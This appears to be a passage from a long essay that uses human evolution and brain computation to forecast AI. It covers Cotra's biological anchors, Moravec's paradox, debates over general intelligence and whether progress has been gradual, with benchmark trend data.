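Forecasters have also drawn opposite conclusions from human evolution about how hard intelligence is to produce. Some argue that building a mind must be very hard, since natural selection had a whole planet and hundreds of millions of years to do it. Others argue that engineers should be able to do it, since they can plan and natural selection produced intelligence without foresight.

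In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, Shulman and Bostrom (2012) find the second argument in the work of the roboticist Hans Moravec and the philosopher David Chalmers. Moravec compared intelligence to flight, which birds, bats and insects had shown to be possible before people mastered it. Chalmers's version concludes that people can probably build human-level AI "before long". That conclusion needs a further premise about how good engineers are at such problems, and evolution can't provide the evidence for that premise.

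Years, the unit used in the first argument, are a poor measure of difficulty because much of evolution's time passed while animals grew up and bred, whereas a computer might simulate a generation in seconds. Computation is the usual choice for a fairer comparison, since brains and computers both do it.

### Two ways to count

Ajeya Cotra made the best-known of these estimates. In 2020, the foundation Open Philanthropy asked her to estimate when human-level AI would arrive (Astral Codex Ten, *Biological Anchors*). *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) estimates how many arithmetical operations it would take, using 2020 methods, to train a "transformative" model, meaning one that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra based her estimates on six comparisons with biology, which she called anchors.

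Cotra's evolution anchor estimates the computation done by all nervous systems over evolution. She dates the first neurons to about 600 million years ago, or roughly 10¹⁶ seconds. She assumes that 10²¹ animals were alive at any time, and that the average animal's nervous system did about 10,000 operations a second, like that of a nematode, a tiny worm. Multiplying the three numbers gives 10⁴¹ operations.

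Larger animals hardly affect the total because worms are so numerous. By Cotra's figures, the brains of today's seven billion people together do about 7 × 10²⁴ operations a second, slightly less than the worms' 10²⁵, and for nearly all of evolutionary history there were far fewer people or none.

The lifetime anchor instead counts the operations one human brain performs before a person reaches full productivity. If a brain does about 10¹⁵ operations a second and this takes 32 years, or about 10⁹ seconds, the total is about 10²⁴ operations, which is 17 orders of magnitude below the evolution anchor.

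Cotra's other four anchors fall between them. Three of these assume a neural network with roughly the brain's processing power. They differ in their horizon, which is how much experience it takes to tell whether a change has made the model better or worse. The table gives Cotra's median for each anchor and the weights that Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, lists in its summary of her work.

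| Anchor | Assumption about training | Median number of operations | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | As much as one brain does by age 32, adjusted upwards | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | Feedback after a second to 17 minutes | 10³¹ | 15% |
| Genome | Only as many adjustable numbers as the genome has bytes | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Feedback after 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
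| Long horizon | Feedback after days to decades | 10³⁸ | 20% |
| Evolution | As much as all nervous systems have ever done | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these | More than any anchor predicts | – | 10% |

### How far training has come

Google's language model PaLM took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations to train, according to Epoch AI, so developers had passed the raw lifetime figure by 2022. One of the largest published estimates, for xAI's Grok 4 in 2025, is about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, which is 500 times the lifetime figure and 200 times PaLM's total. The two models came out a little over three years apart, so the largest training runs grew about fivefold a year. Companies rarely publish these numbers, and some have probably trained larger models since.

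But Cotra did not expect 10²⁴ operations to be enough. Even assuming the lifetime anchor was right, her median estimate was about 1,000 times higher, at 10²⁷. One reason was that AI systems already needed far more data than people do. GPT-3, for example, had read about as much as a person could in 100 lifetimes. Babies are also born knowing some things that a machine might have to learn, such as what faces look like. Finally, Cotra cited a brief investigation by Christiano, who found that human artefacts tend to cost 1,000 to 100,000 times more to manufacture than their natural counterparts.

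She then raised the median to 10²⁸, because companies could already afford smaller amounts and would probably have built a transformative model if those were enough. Grok 4 used a twentieth of the lifetime anchor's raised median.

That comparison leaves out improvements in training methods. According to Astral Codex Ten's 2026 retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Epoch AI's data suggest that methods have become about three times as efficient each year. Five years at that rate would make each operation in Grok 4's training equivalent to 243 of Cotra's 2020 operations. The whole run would be equivalent to about 1.2 × 10²⁹ of them, above her adjusted median after all.

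Cotra counted a model as transformative if it raised the world's rate of economic growth roughly tenfold, and no AI system has done that yet. Under the lifetime anchor, there were even odds that 10²⁸ operations would be enough, so anyone who believed in the anchor should have lost a good deal of confidence in it. The result doesn't show that the most heavily trained models are 500 times past human level, or that they must be below it. A child's brain starts with the results of a very long evolutionary search, which the lifetime anchor doesn't count, and the figure of 10¹⁵ operations a second is a rough guess.

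Training compute would have to grow to 2 × 10¹⁴ times what Grok 4 used to reach the evolution anchor of 10⁴¹ operations. That would take about 20 years at fivefold growth a year, or about 26 at 3.6-fold growth, the rate Astral Codex Ten takes from Epoch AI. Part of the recent growth came from companies spending more, and they can't keep multiplying their budgets for decades, so neither figure is a forecast. At Cotra's optimistic estimate for 2020 of 10¹⁷ operations per dollar, 10⁴¹ operations would cost about ten billion times the world's yearly output.

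### A measure of difficulty or an upper limit

Yudkowsky objected in 2021 that brains and computers use computation so differently that we can't estimate how much one will need from how much the other has used. Moravec's comparison with flight illustrates the problem. Birds showed that flight was possible, but nobody could have calculated how much petrol the Wright brothers needed by counting every wingbeat since the first bird.

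Yudkowsky also expected researchers to find new methods that wouldn't fit a smooth trend in efficiency. Astral Codex Ten judges that no such break had happened by 2026. According to *Bio Anchors*, a page on the debate, Yudkowsky reluctantly suggested an anchor of his own, somewhere between evolution and a human childhood, and thought new methods would move AI towards the childhood end. He and Cotra therefore agreed on the outer limits, but these are so far apart that the two could still disagree widely.

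Cotra's forecast from her anchors, with a median of about 2050, now looks too late to most forecasters. Astral Codex Ten attributes the error mainly to her assumption that training methods would improve by about 30% a year. Tom Davidson's 2023 update of the model made a similar assumption and gave 2043. With Epoch AI's figures, it gives 2030. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, report that forecasts from trends in computation now centre on the 2030s. The choice of anchors mattered much less. The model's forecast barely changes if we keep only the anchor that Astral Codex Ten finds most plausible, a human brain with a horizon of hours to days. How the forecast has fared is therefore weak evidence for or against biology as a guide.

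Cotra defends the evolution anchor as an upper limit. Someone who copied evolution on a computer would need no more computation than evolution used, and an engineer should be able to do better, for instance with smaller populations and clearer tests of fitness. She thought there was only about a 10% chance that training would take more. Open Philanthropy's co-founder Holden Karnofsky defends the whole method in the same way in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. He agrees with most of the specific criticisms he has heard but still finds the method useful.

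This is a good answer to Yudkowsky's objection, because a program that reran evolution would use computation much as evolution did. But the limit is probably very loose. Shulman and Bostrom point out that much of evolution's work went into things other than intelligence, such as the contest between immune systems and parasites, and that evolution keeps producing mutations that have always been lethal. They thought an engineer might need 5, 10 or even 25 orders of magnitude less computation, but found no good way to choose among these figures. If Christiano is right that selection mostly didn't favor the abilities that set humans apart, the gap between evolution's total and what a direct search would need is even larger.

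Other estimates of the total vary widely. Shulman and Bostrom imagined simulating a billion years of animal evolution on a computer within a single year. Their figures imply between about 3 × 10³⁸ and 3 × 10⁵¹ operations, depending mostly on how much detail the simulation of each neuron needs. In *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, Ahuja and Schmidt (2023) started from energy instead of neurons. They got 2 × 10⁴⁰ operations by assuming that nature turns energy into computation as efficiently as the human body does, and 6 × 10⁴⁰ by assuming it is as efficient as the brain. An earlier calculation, which assumed that computation uses the least energy physics allows, gave 10⁴⁵.

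The limit of 10⁴¹ operations could also be too low. Evolution had a physical world to test animals in, but a programmer would have to simulate one. Ahuja and Schmidt cite one estimate that this would add at most a trivial amount, and another that simulating the whole Earth molecule by molecule would take 10⁶⁰ operations. Shulman and Bostrom doubt that anyone would need such realism, since a simpler environment designed to reward reasoning might well work better than nature. A more serious worry is that evolution on Earth may have been lucky.

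### We could only have seen a success

Intelligent observers will always find that intelligence evolved on their own planet, however rare that is. Because of this observer selection effect, Shulman and Bostrom argue, we can't tell from human evolution alone whether intelligence evolves on most planets with life or on one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰. Cotra's total covers only one planet, so it is an upper limit only if one planet is usually enough for intelligence to evolve. If intelligence evolves on one in a million, an engineer who copied evolution should expect to need a million attempts, or 10⁴⁷ operations. Ahuja and Schmidt list a correction of up to a factor of a million.

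How much we can learn from our own existence depends on a disputed rule of reasoning. Shulman and Bostrom illustrate it with the toss of a fair coin. If it lands heads, God creates ten people in numbered rooms, and if it lands tails, a thousand. You find yourself in one of the first ten rooms.

Under the self-sampling assumption, you should reason as if you were a random member of all the people who exist. If the coin landed heads, you were certain to be in one of the first ten rooms, and if it landed tails, you had a 1% chance, so the probability of heads is 100/101. Under the self-indication assumption, you should also favour possibilities in which more people exist. That makes tails 100 times as likely as heads before you see your room number, and seeing it brings the odds back to even.

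The self-indication assumption strongly favours the view that intelligence evolves easily, because many more observers like us would then exist. In the example of the planets, it multiplies the odds of easy evolution by about 10¹⁰⁰⁰, which would outweigh almost any evidence from biology. Shulman and Bostrom note that some people will object to settling a question about nature with so little observation. The assumption also implies that the universe contains infinitely many observers like us, provided we initially give this any probability above zero.

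Under the self-sampling assumption, our existence is almost no evidence of how hard it is for intelligence to evolve, at least if the group we compare ourselves with is all evolved intelligent beings. We then have to look for evidence that observers weren't bound to find.

### Crows, octopuses and hard steps

Observers were bound to find intelligence among their own ancestors, but not necessarily in other branches of the tree of life. Convergent evolution, in which separate lineages independently evolve a similar trait, is therefore more informative than the human case.

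The last ancestor that humans shared with octopuses was a tiny wormlike animal that lived at least 560 million years ago. Octopuses later evolved large nervous systems and good memories, and they came to use tools. Crows, whose line separated from ours about 300 million years ago, make tools from sticks and leaves. Without training, a captive crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food.

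Suppose that clever animals outside the observers' own ancestry appear on 1% of inhabited planets under one theory and on all of them under another. Finding crows on Earth then multiplies the odds of the second theory relative to the first by 100. So evolving a crow's abilities from a simple nervous system was probably not extraordinarily hard.

Evidence from animals that evolved intelligence separately only partly avoids the selection effect. Crows, octopuses and humans all inherited neurons from a common ancestor, and Shulman and Bostrom say nervous systems evolved only once. That step could have taken enormous luck, or the ancestor could have had a hidden feature that made later intelligence possible. Eyes, for example, evolved many times, but they all rely on proteins already present in a shared ancestor. A crow's type of brain might also be unable to develop much further, much as a chess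 program can't easily learn other tasks.

No other lineage has made the final step to human-level ability, but this is hard to interpret because the first species to make the step may prevent others from following.

The timing of human evolution provides some evidence about this last step. The physicist Brandon Carter proposed a model in which evolution must complete several hard steps in order, each of which would normally take longer than a planet stays habitable. On the rare planets where evolution completes all of them, the chance that it has done so by a given time is proportional to that time raised to the power of the number of steps. Humans appeared about 80% of the way through Earth's habitable period. With seven hard steps, only 0.8⁷, or 21%, of successful planets would have finished this early. With 20 steps, about 1% would have. Our early arrival is therefore evidence against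 a long series of hard steps.

Robin Hanson illustrated another consequence with the example of a burglar who has one hour to pick several locks. If we hear only about the burglars who succeed, the hardest locks all seem to have taken about the same time, whether they would normally take ten hours or a million years. Bacteria spent two billion years on their own, and Karpathy inferred from this that the next step was very hard. On this model he could be right that it was hard, but we can't tell how hard from the length of the wait.

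Hard steps in successful histories also tend to be widely spaced. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that more than one is unlikely to have occurred in the six million years since the human and chimpanzee lines split, though a single one remains possible.

### Why difficulty doesn't settle speed

Knowing exactly how difficult transformative AI is to build wouldn't tell us how fast takeoff would be, because hard and easy problems alike can be solved gradually or suddenly. Suppose we knew that transformative AI required 10³⁶ operations. If developers started from Grok 4's level and made their training runs five times larger each year, they would get there in about 13 years. They would pass 10³⁵ about a year and a half earlier, but we still couldn't tell whether a model trained with that many operations would do much of the same work or hardly any.

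We can't use Cotra's estimates to decide between these cases, because she partly assumed gradual progress in making them. She doubted the lifetime anchor partly because it implied that world economic growth would leap from about 3% to about 30% a year with no intermediate stage, and technologies rarely advance like that. Citing her estimates as evidence for a gradual takeoff would therefore be circular.

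## Whether evolved limits carry over to machines

Estimates based on the brain suggest how much computation a machine might need to match a person, but they leave open whether the machine would also have a person's limits. People who argue about this tend to mix up four claims:

- Brains are small, slow and short of working memory, and machines don't have to be.
- Every intelligence is specialised for the tasks that shaped it, so neither primates nor machines are general.
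- Language models inherit primate limits because they learn from text that primates wrote.
- Human thought is already universal, so nothing lies far above it.

One can accept some of these and reject others. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, insists that human intelligence is specialised but expects machines to outdo people at many things.

### What a brain has no room for

William Shanks spent several years calculating pi by hand to 707 digits, but a mistake made every digit after the 527th wrong. Moravec (1991), in *The Universal Robot*, compares this with a computer that calculated more than a billion digits during a few months of testing in 1989.

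Several features of the brain limit how much people can calculate in their heads. The brain's size is limited because a baby's skull has to fit through the birth canal and the body has to feed the brain. The connections between neurons fire only 1 to 100 times a second on average (Erdil, 2024, *Moravec's paradox and its implications*), while a computer chip goes through billions of cycles a second. Working memory is also tiny. Multiplying two ten-digit numbers by the method taught in school takes 100 single-digit multiplications, and hardly anyone can keep track of the results without paper. In chess, if each player has about 30 possible moves at every turn, the next four moves can go in about 810,000 ways, and people can't search through them all as a computer does.

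Language models can work with far more information at once than people can. Karpathy compares the text in a model's context to working memory, and its knowledge of the training text to a hazy recollection. According to Patel, Llama 3 holds about 320 kilobytes for each token in its context, roughly 35 million times as much as its weights store per token of training text. Erdil notes that many models can read 50,000 words in ten seconds and then answer complex questions about them fairly accurately. A person reading 250 words a minute would need more than three hours to read the same text.

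But this extra capacity hasn't made machines better at everything. Erdil estimates that a single H100, a chip widely used for AI, has about as much processing power as a brain. The leading systems use at least as much computation as a brain and learn from much more data. If they also learned as efficiently, he argues, they would be superhuman by now, so the brain must have better algorithms for at least some tasks. Machines are free of the brain's physical limits, but developers still have to find methods that use the extra capacity well.

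Evolution was also limited in the designs it could reach. Natural selection never gave an animal steel bones or wheels, as Yudkowsky points out, because no series of small, useful changes leads to them. Engineers could still use steel and wheels to build cars. There may be good designs for minds that evolution couldn't reach for the same reason, though nobody can say how much better than evolved minds they would be.

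Other limits come from the problems themselves. In AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan gives the example of medicine, where an AI system can't quickly become superhuman if the knowledge it needs doesn't exist yet. Computer scientists also have strong reasons to think that no fast general method exists for thousands of mathematical problems known as NP-complete. A larger memory helps with bigger cases of these problems, but the work grows so quickly with size that machines soon can't finish it either.

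### Whether any intelligence is general

François Chollet, who created the programming library Keras, argued in a 2017 essay that general intelligence does not exist. He wrote that humans are good at being human in the same way that an octopus is good at being an octopus. He cited the "no free lunch" theorem, which shows that no problem-solving method beats random chance across all possible problems.

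A small case shows why the theorem is true. Suppose a program is given the results of two coin flips and has to guess the third. Three flips have eight possible sequences. If all eight are equally likely, heads and tails follow each opening pair equally often, so every rule for guessing, however clever, is right half the time.

In *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2017), Yudkowsky answered that we don't live in a world where every sequence is equally likely. In our world, a thousand heads in a row is a very good reason to expect another, which it wouldn't be if all sequences were equally likely. Under an old rule due to Laplace, the probability of heads after *M* heads and *N* tails is (*M* + 1) / (*M* + *N* + 2), so after four heads and no tails it is 5/6. The rule starts with no information about which way a coin leans, yet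 after a couple of hundred flips it predicts almost as well as a rule given the coin's bias from the start.

A person is more general still, because they also notice when the flips repeat a pattern such as heads, tails, tails. So we can rank learners by how many of the world's regularities they can pick up, though none would do well in a world without regularities. Humans rank high. Their ancestry didn't prepare them to live on the Moon, for example, but they can work there because the laws of physics are the same.

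Chollet's later argument, in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), depends less on the theorem. He accepts that the tasks that matter in our universe are a special selection from all possible tasks, and turns to evidence of human abilities and limits. People can quickly and almost perfectly find the shortest route through a small number of points on a map. When they have to find the longest route, they do worse than a very simple rule that always goes to the farthest point. They are excellent at fitting shapes together in two dimensions, much worse in three, and practically helpless in four. Chollet connects this pattern to brain circuits that evolved for navigating a flat landscape.

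He compares the mind to the body. Human bodies evolved for running on the savannah, and they can climb Everest and play basketball, but they would die almost anywhere else in the universe. On this view, generality is a matter of degree, and evolution produced a good deal of it because it favors adaptability.

The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports on a late 2025 podcast in which LeCun said that humans only think they are general, and said of our chess playing, "We suck." Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He agreed that any finite system has to specialise to some extent, but said that a brain could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He also found it amazing that people whose brains evolved for hunting and gathering had invented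 chess.

LeCun and three co-authors responded to this argument early the next year in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026). They say that real people can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems with their limited time, memory and attention, and that people feel general because they can't perceive their own blind spots. For example, Magnus Carlsen is the best human chess player, but he isn't good at chess compared with a computer.

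The two sides mostly agree on the facts. Both accept that people are bad at chess compared with computers but can learn a remarkable range of things their ancestors never did. They disagree about whether "general" is the right word for that range. Hassabis's use of the word doesn't help much with forecasting, because a system can be general in his sense and still fall well short of a person. He counts today's AI models as approximate universal computers, like brains, yet he said at Davos in January 2026 that current systems were "nowhere near" human-level AGI, according to Fortune (2026).

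Goldfeder and colleagues also make a more practical argument. If a system has limited energy for learning, it should do better by concentrating on a few tasks than by spreading itself over many. This is partly right, but it depends on how much the tasks have in common. Suppose a developer has 100 units of training to use on ten tasks. If nothing carries over between tasks, each gets 10. If half of the training, such as learning to read, helps with all ten, the developer can put 50 units into that and 5 into each task, so each task benefits from 55. A specialist trained with all 100 units is still better at its one task. But training ten separate specialists to level 55 would take 550 units, while the general system reaches that level on all ten tasks with 100.

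None of this limits how capable machines can become. If intelligence is always specialised, a machine will be specialised for whatever its developers train it on, which could include tasks people are very bad at. The limit would be how far its skills extend beyond its training. OpenAI Five, a program that played the video game *Dota 2*, is a discouraging early example. Chollet writes that it trained on 45,000 years' worth of play and beat top human players, but players who weren't champions found reliable ways to beat it within days of its public release. It could also handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters. Language models have a much broader range, but their abilities are still very uneven.

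### Moravec's paradox

In the early 1970s, researchers at MIT and Stanford connected cameras and robot arms to computers that could already solve calculus problems. The reasoning programs worked about as well as first-year college students, but the robots took hours to find and pick up a few blocks, and often failed completely. Moravec found the same contrast two decades later. Two desk-sized computers could play chess at the level of the world's top 100 players, as long as someone typed in the moves, but the only robot available to move the pieces was complex and unreliable.

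Moravec's paradox is that tasks people find easy are often hard to build into machines, and vice versa. Moravec explained this by evolution. Animals have depended on seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and large parts of the brain have become very efficient at both. We don't notice how impressive this is because every healthy person can do it. He estimated that a computer would need a billion operations a second just to do what the human retina does, which at the time took one of the world's best supercomputers. Abstract reasoning is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and people are bad at it in absolute terms, though until recently nothing else could match them.

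If this explanation is right, machines should become good at mathematics, chess and other skills that humans acquired recently before they become good at perception and movement.

Erdil thinks a skill's age alone isn't enough to make it hard for machines, because basic communication is old too, yet computers exchange information much faster than people do. He adds that getting better at the skill must also have brought large gains in fitness. A slightly better speaker gained little among animals that couldn't understand, so he thinks selection on communication was weak until humans had a fast-changing culture. He also argues that selection should have left people roughly equal in the skills it worked on, so a large gap between the average person and the best person, after similar amounts of practice, is a sign that machines will acquire that skill early.

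A reader of Erdil's essay objected that people also differ greatly in movement, since hardly anyone could match an Olympic gymnast, however much they trained. Another reader replied that the argument is about older activities, such as walking and running. The fastest marathon takes about two hours, and an ordinary 30-year-old can walk the distance in about nine, or 4.5 times as long. An ordinary person given 4.5 times as long to think still wouldn't beat the best chess players. This measure is hard to apply, though, because nearly everyone practises walking every day and few people practise chess.

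Erdil used this reasoning in December 2024 to predict which work AI would take over first. His list included the abstract parts of mathematics and science, software engineering, novels, music and digital art, and substantial parts of senior management. He expected AI to take longer to replace car mechanics, plumbers and surgeons.

### An objection about which tasks people count

Narayanan argues that nobody has tested Moravec's paradox, and that it comes from the tasks AI researchers choose to discuss. Many tasks are easy for both people and machines, such as judging how bright a picture is or playing noughts and crosses, and researchers find them too dull to mention. Others seem to be hard for both, such as predicting hit songs or deciphering lost scripts, and few serious researchers work on them. If we leave out both groups, the remaining tasks are those on which people and machines differ,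 so tasks that are hard for one will seem to be easy for the other.

This is a strong objection to using the paradox as a general law, but a weaker one to Moravec's narrower observation that machines took decades to learn things any toddler can do. That observation still needs explaining.

Narayanan also doubts the evolutionary explanation. The reasoning programs that Moravec admired worked in closed domains such as chess, where the rules are completely known, and failed elsewhere. In open domains such as law or science, reasoning depends on common sense, which is supposed to be one of the old abilities that are hard for machines. Abstract reasoning may therefore not be a separate skill that a machine can acquire without common sense. Moravec knew about part of this problem, and mentions that a medical program might prescribe an antibiotic for a broken bicycle because it has no information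 about what a bicycle is.

Computer vision is the best counterexample to Moravec's paradox. People used to cite it as a standard case of the paradox because sight is ancient and has been under intense selection. Around 2012, programs suddenly became much better at recognising objects. The main ideas behind them dated from the 1980s, before Moravec's book on the subject came out, and they had been held back largely by a lack of computing power.

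Moravec also expected machines to go through roughly the same stages as animals. He thought robots would match reptiles by about 2010 and might be as smart as monkeys around 2030, once they could simulate their surroundings. Reasoning programs would develop separately, and researchers would combine them with robots in the 2030s. Language models learned to reason in words without going through a reptile stage.

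### The uneven abilities of current systems

In 2026, Oriol Vinyals, who co-leads Google's Gemini models, described current models as strong at code and mathematics, according to The Decoder. This is consistent with Moravec's argument and Erdil's forecast. But Erdil's forecast was a fairly safe prediction about software, because language models could already write useful code when he made it.

A more systematic comparison gives mixed results. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) estimates eight abilities of several AI systems from test items that each require some of those abilities. Two Gemini 3 models had the highest overall estimates. The systems differed in overall level, but their abilities ranked in largely the same order. The strongest included memory for facts, language, and social cognition (understanding other people). The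 weakest included planning and simulating actions, working out how to use things to reach a goal, and object permanence (knowing that an object still exists when it is out of sight).

Object permanence fits the evolutionary account very well. It is an old ability that human infants develop before they can talk, and chimpanzees can track hidden food too. Social cognition doesn't fit at all. Many biologists think that life in groups was a main reason why primate brains grew. *AI: The Great Flood* reproduces a 1997 passage in which Moravec imagined human abilities as a landscape slowly flooding as computers improved, with social interaction on the high peaks, next to locomotion. On his account, social interaction should have been one of the last abilities that computers matched.

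Passing test items about people is much easier than dealing with people in person, but that doesn't explain why scores on the same set of tests are so much higher for social cognition than for object permanence.

The supply of training data explains the difference better. Novels, letters and online arguments are full of people working out what other people think. Hardly anyone writes down that a ball behind a cup is still there, because every reader knows it. Erdil includes data in his account, and expects AI to do well early in areas where it can learn from far more examples than a person sees in a lifetime.

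A third explanation is how easily results can be checked. Narayanan suggests that machines do well where they can get immediate and accurate feedback on millions of attempts, as in chess, and less well in areas such as law, where they can't. The table gives a rough judgement of what each explanation would predict if it were the only factor.

| Ability | Current AI | By evolutionary age | By supply of data | By ease of checking |
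|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code and mathematics | Strong | Early | Early | Early |
| Language | Strong | Early | Early | Late |
| Social cognition, on test items | Strong | Late | Early | Late |
| Recognising objects in photographs | Strong | Late | Early | Early |
| Object permanence | Weak | Late | Late | Early |

Data supply is the only explanation that fits every row. But there are only five cases, and several entries are debatable. It is also easier to see that a kind of data was plentiful after a system has learned from it.

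Evolutionary age and data supply often lead to the same prediction, because people rarely write about abilities that everyone has. For example, handling objects is an ancient ability, few records exist of the exact forces a hand applies, and a robot has to practise in real time and may break things. All three explanations predict slow progress in robotics, so slow progress isn't evidence for one over the others. Social cognition and vision are more informative because they are also old abilities, but people have recorded enormous numbers of examples of them. Machines did well at both earlier than the age of these abilities would suggest.

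Machines took a long time to acquire the perception and movement skills needed for driving, but they did acquire them. In 2019, Chollet cited a finding that 30 million training situations weren't enough for a neural network to learn to drive by copying examples. Narayanan now describes self-driving cars as much safer than human drivers, more than 15 years after Waymo began testing them on public roads.

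Senior management would be a better test of the evolutionary account than robotics. The skill is very recent and people differ enormously in it, so the account predicts that AI will succeed at it early. But the quality of the work is hard to check and there is little good data on it, a shortage Erdil expects to be particularly severe. He also sees social and legal reasons to keep people in these jobs. He therefore predicts that AI will make managers much more productive rather than replace them.

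### Whether human text sets a ceiling

Models can take in a book in seconds but have trouble with something infants understand. This profile counts against the simplest version of the claim that models inherit primate limits, since they would then have the same strengths and weaknesses as people. Their weaknesses come partly from what people leave out of their writing, which is different from what people are unable to do.

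Even a pure imitator can do better than the people it imitates. Suppose 1,000 people answer a question, 400 of them get it right, and the other 600 give many different wrong answers. The right answer is the most common one, so a model that gives the most likely answer will be right every time, although most people were wrong. But when most people make the same mistake, the model will learn it, and the human limit will carry over.

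Karpathy told Patel that human text may hold models back in another way. Agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, aren't very good at going beyond what exists on the internet, and he thinks they might do better if they memorized less. He would like researchers to remove much of the knowledge and keep what he calls a "cognitive core" of problem-solving strategies.

If a program can check the results, reinforcement learning can improve a model beyond the human examples it learned from. Training rewards attempts that pass the check, so no one has to know the solution in advance, and developers can keep giving the model harder problems.

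The human text still matters because the model must succeed occasionally to learn. If it succeeds once in 1,000 attempts on average, it has a 95% chance of at least one success in 3,000 attempts. At one success in a billion, that chance falls to about 0.0003%, so training will almost certainly have nothing to reward. In subjects where answers can be checked, human text therefore gives the model a starting point more than it limits how good the model can become.

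Board games provided the first clear demonstration. AlphaGo started by learning from many human games. Less than two years later, its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned Go from scratch by playing against itself and became far better than any human in three days. AlphaZero did the same in chess. Self-play solves the problem of rare successes because the opponent is always equally strong and one side usually wins.

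Chollet objected in 2019 that no one had found a use for AlphaGo and AlphaZero outside board games. Few real tasks have rules that settle who has won. Where people have to score the work, as in law, their judgement limits how good the result can be. That limit is usually higher than their own ability to do the work, since it is easier to recognise a good proof or joke than to come up with one.

Yudkowsky has a more general reply to the idea of a ceiling. Human civilisation taught itself through what he calls a certain sort of self-play, and "we didn't learn from aliens." People now know things their ancestors could not have taught them. So a group of learners can surpass its examples even without a perfect checker, though humans had the help of experiments and took thousands of years.

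### Whether anything lies above human thought

According to the most optimistic of the four claims, humans crossed a threshold that chimpanzees never did. Chimpanzees will never solve some of the problems that people solve. A person with language, paper and enough patience can follow any computation step by step, and can invent new words for any new idea. On this view, a superior machine might be faster than people, but it could not understand anything that people couldn't.

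This may be true, but it leaves open how long the understanding would take. At Shanks's pace, calculating a billion digits of pi would take millions of years, so he could have done it only in principle. Goldfeder and colleagues' reply to Hassabis applies here too, since people always work with limited time and memory. If a machine can do in a day what would take a human team 10,000 years, it makes little difference to the team that they could have done it eventually.

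It is also easier to understand an explanation than to think of it first. Yudkowsky gives the example of showing someone from 1517 the design for an air conditioner. They wouldn't recognise it as a way to cool a house, because they don't know how pressure affects temperature. They could presumably learn this from a good teacher, but they couldn't count on a rival who knows more physics to explain the plan.

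The writer James Miles makes a biological version of the claim in *We're as Smart as the Universe Gets*. He argues that natural selection stopped favoring greater intelligence once people could hold large groups together through shared ideas. He says the same would happen to any other species that got that far, so even visitors from another planet would be no cleverer than us. He also says their average IQ would be around 100, but this adds little to his argument because test designers set the human average at 100.

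Miles offers no direct evidence that selection for intelligence stopped at that point. But if he is right, his argument makes it more likely that machines can go further. In his account, evolution stopped because nothing rewarded further gains in intelligence, whereas AI developers do reward them. It would also be a strange coincidence if natural selection had stopped at exactly the highest intelligence any mind could reach.

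## Whether AI progress has been gradual under selection for usefulness

If machines can surpass human ability, Christiano predicted they would do so in many small steps rather than one large one, because developers would select AI systems for usefulness all along. Developers have now spent several years and hundreds of billions of dollars selecting systems in roughly this way, so their results test his prediction more directly than primate evolution can.

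The simplest way to tell a jump from ordinary progress is to convert each gain into years of earlier progress. If the record on some measure has risen by 6 points a year and a new system beats it by 60, that is ten years of progress at once, and Christiano was wrong about that measure. A gain of 3 points would be nothing unusual. Fast progress without a jump doesn't count against him. Astral Codex Ten compares this kind of progress to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but dangerously steep. In the forecast by Davidson that prompted the comparison, AI goes from being able to do 20% of human jobs to all of them in about three years, with no break in the trend.

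The test is also asymmetric. A smooth record up to 2026 supports Christiano's view but is only weak evidence against Yudkowsky's, because he also expects steady growth at first. A large jump would have counted against Christiano's view straight away.

### Two series with small steps

Most records of AI progress are benchmark scores, and each benchmark covers a narrow range of difficulty. Epoch AI therefore combines more than fifty benchmarks into its Capabilities Index. According to Globaia, a website that charts AI trends, Epoch AI estimates each benchmark's difficulty using models tested on several benchmarks, then gives every model a single score. The scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet set at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only the differences between scores are meaningful.

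The best score on the index rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards, according to Epoch AI, which warns that its estimates for models from before 2023 are very uncertain. The individual steps stayed small despite the faster pace. Epoch AI's table lists eleven models that set new records between OpenAI's o1 in December 2024 and Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, and none beat the previous record by more than 3.2 points, which is less than three months of progress at the later pace. The record has also passed from one company to another 12 times since March 2023. Christiano would expect this pattern if somebody usually builds the slightly worse version first.

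A larger step may have come since June. Globaia gives Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 174 in November 2026, 11 to 12 points above the June record, while the trend would have added about 6. Some of this difference may not be real, because Epoch AI refits the whole index as it adds models, which can move old scores by a few points.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures something closer to usefulness. It times skilled people on software tasks and estimates how long a task can take them before a model fails half the time. This 50% time horizon was about two seconds for the best model of 2019 and roughly 17 hours in April 2026. Since 2023 it has doubled every 129 days. *METR Time Horizons* estimates that it doubled every four months over 2024 and 2025, and every three months in 2025 alone.

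Employers also care about reliability, and progress looks less steady when a higher success rate is required. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, METR's late 2025 test of Claude Opus 4.5 found a record time horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes at a 50% success rate, but only 27 minutes at 80%, about the same as older models.

METR also has too few long tasks. The upper end of its estimate for Opus 4.5 was more than 20 hours, which it attributed to limited data. It considers any estimate above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. The best models reached that limit in the spring of 2026, so METR's measure could have missed a jump after that.

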